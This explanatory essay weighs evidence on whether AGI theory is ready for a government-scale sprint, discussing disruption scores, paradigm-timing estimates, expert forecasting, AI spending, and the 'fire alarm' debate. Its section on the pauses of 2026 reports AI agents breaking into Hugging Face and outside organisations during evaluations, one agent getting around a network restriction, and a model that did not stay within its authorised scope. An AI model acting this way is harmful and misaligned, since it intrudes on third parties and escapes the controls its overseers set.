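Citations might show whether new ideas are still overturning old ones. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a widely used measure in 2017, first for patents. For a given paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (j), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (k). Its disruption score is

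(i − j) / (i + j + k).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the new paper made the older work unnecessary, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on that work.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that average disruption had fallen sharply since the mid-twentieth century in every broad field they examined. Critics replied that much of the decline came from the data. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper whose references are missing from the database scores 1, because j and k are both zero. Older records have more of these gaps, which makes older science look more disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk have answered that the decline remains when they account for the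 missing references.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues also raised the problem that reference lists have grown longer. Suppose that in the example above, 20 of the 60 authors who cited only the new paper also cite an older one out of courtesy. The counts become 40, 40 and 20, and the score falls from 0.4 to zero, although the paper is just as influential.

Even a perfect disruption score would be hard to interpret as a sign that the theory is ready for an engineering project. Falling disruption in AI could mean that the basic theory had settled and researchers were filling in the details, as the finalization thesis would predict. It could equally mean that the field had run out of ideas and was still missing an essential one. The scores also arrive late, because analysts commonly wait five years for citations to accumulate. The transformer paper would have received its score in 2022, two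 years after GPT-3. And if a company keeps its best ideas secret, the scores miss them because there is no paper to cite.

### Counting insights

Another approach is to count the discoveries themselves. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model that used a dated list of past AI insights to estimate how quickly they had arrived, then extrapolated from that rate to AGI. Any such model also requires an estimate of how many insights are still missing, which cannot be derived from the list.

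A short list from Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026, shows how sensitive the method is. He gives these landmarks on the way to modern language models:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer
- 2022: training chatbots with human feedback
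- 2024: models that reason step by step before answering

Suppose AGI needs three more discoveries of this kind. Four arrived in the 59 years after 1967, or about one every 15 years, so the next three would take about 44 years. But three of them arrived in the 16 years after 2010, and at that rate the next three would take 16 years. Someone else might also count backpropagation (1986), the standard method for training networks, along with convolutional networks (1989) and the LSTM (1997). That makes seven since 1967, and the forecast becomes about 25 years.

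Adding smaller discoveries to the list should not change the forecast, because the number still missing should rise in proportion. It does here because the rate comes from a list while the three missing discoveries come from intuition, and nothing ensures that the discoveries are the same size in both. Even discoveries on one list may not be comparable in size. For example, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of a decade's efficiency gains to the change from LSTMs to transformers, with much smaller contributions from everything else.

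Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if exactly three discoveries are missing, and they arrive at random once every 5.3 years on average, there is a 10% chance that all three arrive within 6 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 28.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Alexander's list contains only ideas that led to today's language models, because that is what he wanted to trace. A list from 1985 would probably have included expert systems and logic programming, which Japan's planners thought would lead to intelligent machines. The progress in those fields was real, but it didn't lead to today's language models, and a list written today could likewise include ideas that don't lead to AGI. Nobody can test the Median Group's forecast directly until AGI arrives, but a historian could test the method by collecting lists that people wrote in 1975, 1985 and 1995 and checking how well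 they predicted the next landmark.

### Waiting for the next paradigm

Astral Codex Ten uses the same dates in an argument that doesn't depend on how many discoveries remain. Alexander is answering people who say AGI is far away because language models cannot become AGI and the field needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, and asks how long it might take to arrive.

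His estimate uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. If a paradigm has already lasted t years, the rule gives this chance that it will last at least s more:

t / (t + s).

The formula assumes only that we are equally likely to be looking at the paradigm at any point in its life. If its total lifetime is T, the fraction that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The chance of this is t/(t + s).

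Transformers were nine years old in 2026. Setting 9/(9 + s), the chance that the wait lasts longer than s years, to one half gives a median wait of nine years, and setting it to three quarters gives a first quartile of three years. Alexander makes the same calculation for a change as large as deep learning itself. The top row of the table is not in his essay, but it uses the most recent date on his list.

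| Last comparable change | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 9% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 44% |

Testing the rule at every date in a past interval gives no evidence about AI, because the rule would pass however long the interval was. For example, seven years separated deep learning and the transformer. Someone who applied the rule in 2012 would have expected to wait about two more years, and the actual wait was five. Someone who applied it in 2016 would have expected six more years and waited one. The rule's median is too short in the first half of any interval and too long in the second half. Over the whole interval, the actual wait is therefore longer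 than the median half the time and shorter half the time, as it should be for a median.

A fairer test uses only the moments when an earlier paradigm was nine years old. The multi-layer perceptron reached that age in 1976. The rule would have given even odds of a successor by 1985, but the next entry on Alexander's list came in 2010, 34 years after 1976. Under the rule, the chance of a wait at least that long was 21%. If we add backpropagation to the list, the wait from 1976 was ten years, very close to the rule's median of nine, and the wait from backpropagation's ninth year was 15. Deep learning had a successor before it was nine, so it doesn't provide a case. One or two cases are too few to confirm or refute the rule, and the waits change with which paradigms are on the list.

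The assumption that the present is a random moment is also doubtful, because we know more about it than how old the transformer is. Alexander says that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and that AI will soon contribute to the research. He thinks this makes his figures an upper bound on the wait. But he also argues that labs will not risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling up the old one still gets results. That would lengthen the wait, although it would also mean the new paradigm was not needed yet.

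The rule estimates when the next paradigm will arrive, but that paradigm may not supply what AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it does, the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years becomes about a 12% chance of the right one. The rule also cannot handle two new paradigms in succession. When the first arrives, its age is zero, so the formula implies that its successor will arrive immediately.

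Alexander does show that even if AGI needs a new idea, it doesn't follow from this alone that AGI is decades away. He adds that a new paradigm might not take long to exploit, because companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger systems, which they now have. If that is right, a new paradigm could closely resemble the keystone breakthrough that Levin and Maas described, and a government watching for a runway would have little time to notice one.

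### Forecasts that somebody can score

Anyone could start collecting better evidence now by asking the same experts the same precise questions at regular intervals and scoring their answers later. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested part of this in 2020, when they proposed consulting experts periodically about their milestones and using prediction platforms to follow progress.

The organisers would begin with perhaps 20 sub-problems, each with a test that an independent panel could apply. One might be "After a month of work in an unfamiliar company, an agent completes a fixed set of tasks as well as new employees who started on the same day." "Solve continual learning" would not qualify because it doesn't specify a test. The organisers would keep the wording fixed so that nobody could later claim to have meant an easier problem. If a sub-problem turned out to be badly chosen, they would keep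 it and add a better one with its own date.

Twice a year, several dozen experts with different views and employers would answer the same questions about each sub-problem. Is there a known line of attack, and if so, what is it? What is the chance that somebody will pass the test within one, two and five years at present spending? What would the chance be if spending rose tenfold?

The last question measures how much more money would help. Suppose the experts give one problem a 40% chance of being solved within two years at present spending and a 75% chance with ten times the money. For another problem, the figures are 15% and 17%. More money would help with the first, but the second still seems to need a new idea. If the answers for most problems on the list shifted from the second pattern to the first over several rounds, that would be fairly direct evidence that the theory was becoming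 ready for an engineering project.

Organisers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if it isn't. If somebody solves the problem, an expert who said 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and one who said 30% gets 0.49. After a few rounds, a government could give more weight to the experts with the lowest average penalties. This would partly deal with the conflict of interest that Weinberg described, because an expert who exaggerated to attract funding would build up a poor record. One-year questions matter most for this, because AI may change too much in five years to wait that long for the first scores.

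The forecasts about extra money are harder to score, because most problems never get the money. A sponsor could choose a few sub-problems by lottery and increase their funding tenfold. Comparing these with the other sub-problems would show whether the experts were right about where money helps, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a sprint.

Two panels could also estimate how many problems the list leaves out, using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The panels would each list the remaining problems without consulting each other. If one names 20 problems and the other 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together they have named 23 problems, so about two are missing. If the lists have just five in common, the estimated total is 60,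 and half the problems are on neither list.

This estimate is probably too low, because experts trained in the same tradition tend to overlook the same things. It would still give a government a warning that a single list cannot. If the experts' lists overlapped only a little, the sub-problems would not yet be a roadmap, however confident the experts felt about solving each one.

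## What does the behaviour of laboratories and governments reveal?

Laboratories and governments keep much of what they know secret, but they have to act on it, and outsiders can see many of their actions. Those actions can reveal things that members of an expert panel would be unwilling to say. For example, a company that has found a reliable way to turn money into progress will start raising money before it explains why. Levin and Maas therefore suggest that outsiders ask what a well-informed actor knows when it suddenly changes its behaviour.

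The behaviour of laboratories and governments is weaker evidence when something else could easily explain it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the field has reached the runway, then sees behaviour that would be 90% likely if it had and 10% likely if it hadn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If the same behaviour would be 60% likely without a runway, perhaps because it also makes commercial sense, the probability rises only to 27%.

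### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known inference of this kind comes from the Soviet Union. In 1940 the physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. Two years later, Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

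Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British project, told this story when he reviewed David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995. Flyorov was right about the Americans, but Peierls says it is not clear that Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. The Soviet leadership also had better evidence than missing papers. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that a spy's copy of the MAUD Committee's report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the report was a trap.

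Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also reached him. Holloway estimates that it still had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. The bombing had more effect on him than a correct inference from American behaviour, or even the stolen document that confirmed it.

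The silence also began before the large project it is usually taken to reveal. The Smyth Report records that leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold fission papers in the spring of 1939. That agreement failed because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join, but in April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. The United States did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. Someone who noticed the missing papers at the start of 1941, and reasoned as Flyorov did, would have inferred a large project when there was only a small one. The physicists had stopped publishing because they thought a bomb was possible and dangerous, well before anyone could build one.

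Flyorov still had good reason to be suspicious. A busy field had gone quiet, though its members had no products to protect, and even his own discovery had drawn no reply. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, as saying that the lack of an American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

### How much companies now spend

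In 2020, Levin and Maas treated the lack of larger investments in AI as evidence that no research group had made a convincing case that AGI was close. They reasoned that several technology companies could afford to invest far more, and would probably do so if any group made such a case. The largest deal they mentioned was Microsoft's commitment of $1 billion to OpenAI over several years.

The sums have since grown much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. AI investment as a share of GDP is a better figure for comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects American spending on AI and data centres to reach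 about 2% of GDP in 2026. Goldman Sachs, as relayed by AskFuzz, puts it at 1.8%, rising to 2.8% in 2028. The two estimates for 2026 are about 4.5 to 5 times Levin and Maas's yardstick of 0.4%.

In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.4% of GDP is about $130 billion. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than that.

| | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
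| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| AGI sprint at 0.4% of US GDP | about $130 billion |

Levin and Maas were therefore wrong to think a project on this scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". But the companies are getting close to their financial limits. In the first nine months of 2026 the four spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over the same months. It also reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027,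 about $163 billion more than they can cover from their cash.

This growth also makes Levin and Maas's definition of a sprint harder to apply. They described a sprint both as spending on the scale of Apollo and as having 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. In 2020 these were roughly the same sum. Ten times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 would be more than $7 trillion, over a fifth of American GDP, which no government would plausibly pay in peacetime.

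### What the money is for

Capital spending covers far more than the search for AGI. In 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion, about 0.6% of American GDP. This was already above the yardstick, though ChatGPT did not appear until November of that year. Much of the money paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) warns that not all of the big companies' current spending is on AI, while the usual totals leave out private companies and companies outside the United States. Epoch AI tries to isolate spending on data centres by projecting the 2015–2022 trend in purchases of computers and comparing it with what businesses have bought since.

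Even money spent on AI may serve existing customers. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's summary of Financial Times reporting. A company with sales growing that fast would build data centres even if its managers thought AGI was 50 years away.

National statistics show a similar pattern. In the third quarter, American businesses increased their investment in information processing equipment at an annual rate of 37.4% and their investment in research and development at 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The faster growth in equipment is consistent with companies mostly paying to expand something they already know how to make, but the statistics cannot establish this. The research figure covers all industries, including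 drugs and cars, and the equipment figure combines chips used to answer customers' questions with chips that laboratories buy for experiments.

Estimates for individual laboratories are a better guide to spending on an AGI project than the total spent on data centres, which it would be misleading to treat as one project's budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. The $5 billion was only about 4% of what a sprint at 0.4% of GDP would have cost that year, though the amount has surely risen a great deal since.

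Some of the spending also reflects fear of rivals. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Suppose a company believes it will lose its entire $3 trillion business if a competitor gets far ahead. Spending $150 billion to prevent this is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 5%, and the threshold is lower if the data centres earn money in the meantime. The spending therefore shows that the company's managers take the possibility seriously, but they could still believe that AGI is probably decades away.

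Internal budgets would be much better evidence. They could help answer a useful question proposed by Levin and Maas, which is whether a laboratory's scientists would know how to spend a vastly larger sum. If managers had turned down a long list of well-designed experiments only because they lacked chips, more money could probably speed up the work. If they had received few such proposals, the obstacle would be a lack of ideas.

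| Item in the budget | More likely on a runway | More likely otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing | Mostly for research and training | Mostly for customers |
| Work on known gaps, such as continual learning | Several methods funded up to full scale | Small exploratory teams |
| Expected return | Depends on a system far more general than today's | Covered by forecast sales of current products |
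| Long-term contracts | Sized to an estimate of what AGI needs | Sized to demand or to rivals' plans |

Company accounts rarely separate spending in this way. SpaceX, which now owns the AI laboratory xAI, has one of the few plans that look hard to justify by current sales. It plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Levin and Maas thought a jump like this would probably mean that a laboratory had found productive uses for the money. It could also mean that investors were willing to provide it. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and a newly listed company has an unusually good opportunity to raise money whether or not its researchers have learned anything new.

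### What laboratories stopped publishing

Plenty of AI research is missing from the published literature. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing it had used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Major developers' average score on the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index's questions changed in between, so the real decline may be smaller or larger than the change in scores.

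The laboratories still publish a lot, but selectively. OpenAI released its mathematical manuscripts but not the model that wrote them, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Outsiders therefore learn what the systems achieved but very little about how to build them.

A commercial motive explains this well. Google published the transformer in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used the design in ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. Any company that saw this would become more careful about publishing its best ideas. The physicists of 1940 had no comparable reason to stop publishing, so their silence was much stronger evidence of a secret project. The AI laboratories also went quiet gradually and unevenly. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how the model was trained.

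A sharper test would compare topics. Suppose the leading laboratories publish 60 papers a year on continual learning and 200 on other subjects. If a general policy of secrecy halved both, the numbers would fall to 30 and 100. If the papers on continual learning fell to 5 while the rest stayed near 200, an observer would have reason to think that somebody had made a discovery in that area. They could also check whether the researchers who wrote those papers had changed jobs or had only stopped talking about their work. Flyorov had this more specific kind of evidence, since other branches of physics had not disappeared from the journals.

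### Governments

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain, and it wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts. The commission did not name a sum, and Congress has not publicly funded such a programme. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running a similar programme.

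The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established on 24 November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI by giving researchers access to the computers and data of the national laboratories. This purpose is more modest than that of the Manhattan Project, to which the founding order compared the mission in urgency and ambition. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $159 million of new project awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). A sprint at 0.4% of GDP would spend about 800 times that amount in a year, though the awards are only part of the mission's cost.

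Official language has become a poor guide to what the government is doing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that on 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and describes the Genesis Mission as "SI-for-Science". The three initiatives it lists are an education scheme, a competition for schools and a pledge by companies to help young people learn about the technology. A foreign analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would see a surge in the autumn of 2026, but much of it would be due to the change in terminology.

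This also makes it hard to interpret the Super Intelligence Force. Gizmodo reported that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October to lead it. Choosing an intelligence chief fits a national security project. But a few days earlier Trump had said he would name someone to oversee a voluntary agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, so the job may be mainly supervision. The force's budget and staff would be a better guide than its name to whether the government wants to build AGI itself.

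Other American policies seem inconsistent with an expectation that AGI will be decisive within a few years. The White House promotes the export of American AI technology to allies, from chips to models. It restricts sales to China, but LaC News24 notes that the rules ban only direct sales of the most advanced chips, so Chinese companies can still use them remotely. A government that thought its rival could reach AGI quickly with enough computing power would have a strong reason to block remote access too.

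China's main programme also aims to spread the use of AI. The State Council's AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025, calls for new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as industry, health care and public services. The plan has no single budget. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest in companies over several years, while 0.4% of China's GDP would be more than 500 billion yuan a year. Some local policies mention general AI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it in 2023, but the Chinese term can mean general-purpose systems such as today's language models as well as AGI.

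None of this rules out a secret programme. Levin and Maas expected persistent rumours if the United States or China began one, because AI research was so open in 2020. Laboratories are now more secretive, and data centres large enough for a sprint are being built for ordinary business, so a project would be easier to hide among them than in 2020.

The lack of a public sprint is also weaker evidence than it was in 2020. A government that believed in a runway then would have had to pay for the project itself, because nobody else was going to. A government that reached the same conclusion in 2026 might decide that companies were already spending enough. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a national project gives some idea of what a government could still add. If spending peaked at 0.8% of GDP, about $244 billion a year and twice Levin and Maas's figure, the project could train a model with about 2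 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Training computation has been growing four to five times a year. At that pace, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies would reach the national project's scale between late 2028 and late 2029. The project would therefore save one or two years. Most of the gain would come from concentrating chips in one training run, because the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is already about three times Epoch's annual budget for the project.

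The signs of a state sprint would therefore be different now. An order to pool the companies' computers, a rule that key researchers need security clearances, or the sudden transfer of staff to a guarded site would be stronger evidence than a large appropriation. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted several of these in *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government project by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure location and the leading laboratories merged more or less voluntarily. There is no public sign of such a site or merger yet, though his forecast has up to two years left.

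### The pauses of 2026

While the spending rose, some of the companies closest to the frontier stopped parts of their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its own models had breached outside organisations. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised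 scope in internal tests.

Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The simplest explanation for the pauses is danger. The companies had found that their agents did harmful things nobody had asked for, and they stopped to add safeguards. The pauses are therefore evidence about how well the companies could control their agents, but only weak evidence about how much theory is missing. An agent can be skilled enough to break into a company's computers and still be unable to learn a new job over several months. Computer intrusion also provides quick, clear feedback, which makes the skill easy to train.

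Amodei also wrote in his essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has seen internal models and data that outsiders have not, so his alarm deserves some weight. But he could sincerely want a slower pace because he thinks AGI is near, because he thinks less general systems are already dangerous, or because he is unsure and wants time to find out.

Reputation and competition could produce the same behaviour. After a public incident, a pause reassures customers and may discourage stricter regulation. A company in the lead also loses less from an agreement to slow down than one trying to catch up, which may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea and Meta did not.

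One way to separate these motives is to look at how much a laboratory gives up with each action. It gives up fairly little by pausing for two weeks, and even less by calling for everyone to slow down. If it stopped training for a year while its competitors continued, public relations would be an unlikely explanation, but the pause would still not prove that AGI was close. The physicists who tried to stop publishing in 1939 gave up credit for important discoveries when nobody yet knew how to make a bomb.

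Investment plans help show how much the companies' expectations changed. In July the four largest spenders expected to invest between $720 billion and $745 billion in 2026. By the end of October, after the pauses and Amodei's essay, they expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion. Meta had raised its minimum by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut its forecast by the same amount because, Fitzgerald reports, some of the capacity it had ordered from other companies was late.

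## Why might the threshold be missed or announced too early?

A government could follow budgets, expert forecasts and test results for years and still misjudge whether the theory is ready. It could fail to notice that the theory was ready, or fund a rushed engineering project before it was.

### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that nothing short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is near. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room while students filled out a questionnaire. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke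 made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks people fail to react to warning signs because they do not want to look frightened. Each person stays calm while checking whether the others are worried, so nobody sees anyone worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and can leave without embarrassment. He expects AI to produce many warning signs, but no shared signal that lets people act on them without embarrassment.

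People may miss the threshold because not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. The timing of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. And researchers tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work is, but work at the frontier is always hard, and better tools soon make it easy. Yudkowsky asked how far back one would have to go to find a time when anything the whole field could do with neural networks would take one graduate student a week today. The most common answer was five years.

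He also doubts that most forecasts come from any model of how AI will progress. At a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. A survey led by Katja Grace found that forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. One group of researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, while another group, asked about automating every occupation, gave even odds of that happening within 121 years.

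Finally, people can explain away any achievement by saying that the task needed less general intelligence than many had thought. Observers did learn this about chess when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though they also learned something about progress in AI.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Readers of the essay pointed out that the researchers who gave the longer estimate had first answered questions about specific occupations, including one they expected to resist automation for an especially long time. A wish to be consistent may explain much of the gap between the estimates. The Wright brothers are also a selected example, and the planners of the atomic bomb and Apollo predicted their schedules well, years ahead. Both groups had inside knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people, but they show that insiders can recognise when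 the theory is ready once it is.

Common knowledge also matters more for an agreement to hold back than for a sprint. A government can start a sprint on its own judgement, even if others dispute it, but an agreement needs several governments to believe that AGI is near and to know that the others believe it too. If Yudkowsky is right, the evidence may lead a government to start a race before it is strong enough to support an agreement to prevent one.

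### Acting on partial evidence

Grace (2021) replied that people rarely wait for an alarm, and that even fire alarms do not work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks real alarms mostly wake sleepers, give people an impersonal reason to be careful, or carry the authority of someone who will object if they stay.

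Grace argues that fear of embarrassment slows people's response to a possible danger but doesn't prevent it. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, somebody gets up to look, and concern grows. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. Grace presumes the report was written because smaller groups were already worried and investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few scientists, and others opposed them until the end.

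These cases show that people can act without an alarm, but they can be slow. Chemists published the ozone hypothesis in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer 13 years later, in 1987. The Manhattan Project took about a quarter of that time. The list also leaves out dangers that nobody took seriously until it was too late. Grace concedes that this gradual process is not obviously adequate for AI.

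The events of 2026 fit her description of how people respond. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, though there was no agreed sign that AGI was near. The concern that year followed real break-ins, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would rest on terrible reasoning, follow a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers.

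But he was right that people would keep disagreeing about what the signs meant. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now converse well and write mathematical papers, and the dispute has moved on to continual learning. It continued even after a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

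People could also support the pauses without an opinion on how close AGI was, because a visible harm had prompted the pauses. A runway would be harder to react to, because nobody gets hurt when it begins.

### Ideas that nobody can list

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more basic reason why a roadmap might leave something out. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claimed to predict the course of history. He argued that history is influenced by the growth of knowledge, which no rational method can predict because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. Someone in 1957 who clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

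Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imaginary conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and by doing so invents it.

Nobody can put a radically new idea on a list of the remaining problems for AGI, because people can list a gap only if they know roughly what would fill it. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in a table, he left spaces for several that nobody had found, and in 1871 he predicted the properties of three of them. Chemists discovered all three within 15 years. His table had looked complete except for the marked gaps, but it had no space for the noble gases, which turned out to need a whole new column.

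People can notice that something is missing before they know what it is. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. He couldn't explain the difference, but it led him and William Ramsay to argon, the first noble gas to be isolated. In AI, an ability that stays weak while everything else improves could be a similar clue.

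The argument also doesn't prevent anyone from estimating how often such ideas have been needed. MacIntyre accepted that human affairs contain statistical regularities. For example, he thought a well-defined problem is likely to be solved sooner if more qualified scientists work on it, which is close to Levin and Maas's idea of a runway. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out Scott Alexander's estimate of the wait for the next paradigm, because Alexander doesn't predict what the paradigm will be.

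A forecaster can also make a conditional forecast without predicting a discovery, for example that ten times the money would produce AGI within five years if no new idea is needed. Mises Wire, an online publication of the free-market Mises Institute, mentions a similar objection, that Marx was only describing tendencies that were not inevitable. A government that forgets the forecaster's condition will be too confident.

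### A compact core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argued in detail in 2025 that AGI will come from an idea nobody has had yet. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira summarises Byrnes's view that language models will level off before they become truly dangerous, and that the threat will come from "brain-like AGI". This would use a form of reinforcement learning in which one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to judge them.

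Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people used that one brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, though evolution never selected them for any of these. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple "core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it.

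Byrnes thinks language models lack this core because they get most of their ability from imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Most of the work would therefore come before the system looked relevant to AGI. After that, he expects researchers to need at most about 30 person-years, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. He guesses a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using on language models in 2022. If so, the discovery would closely resemble the keystone breakthrough that Levin and Maas described.

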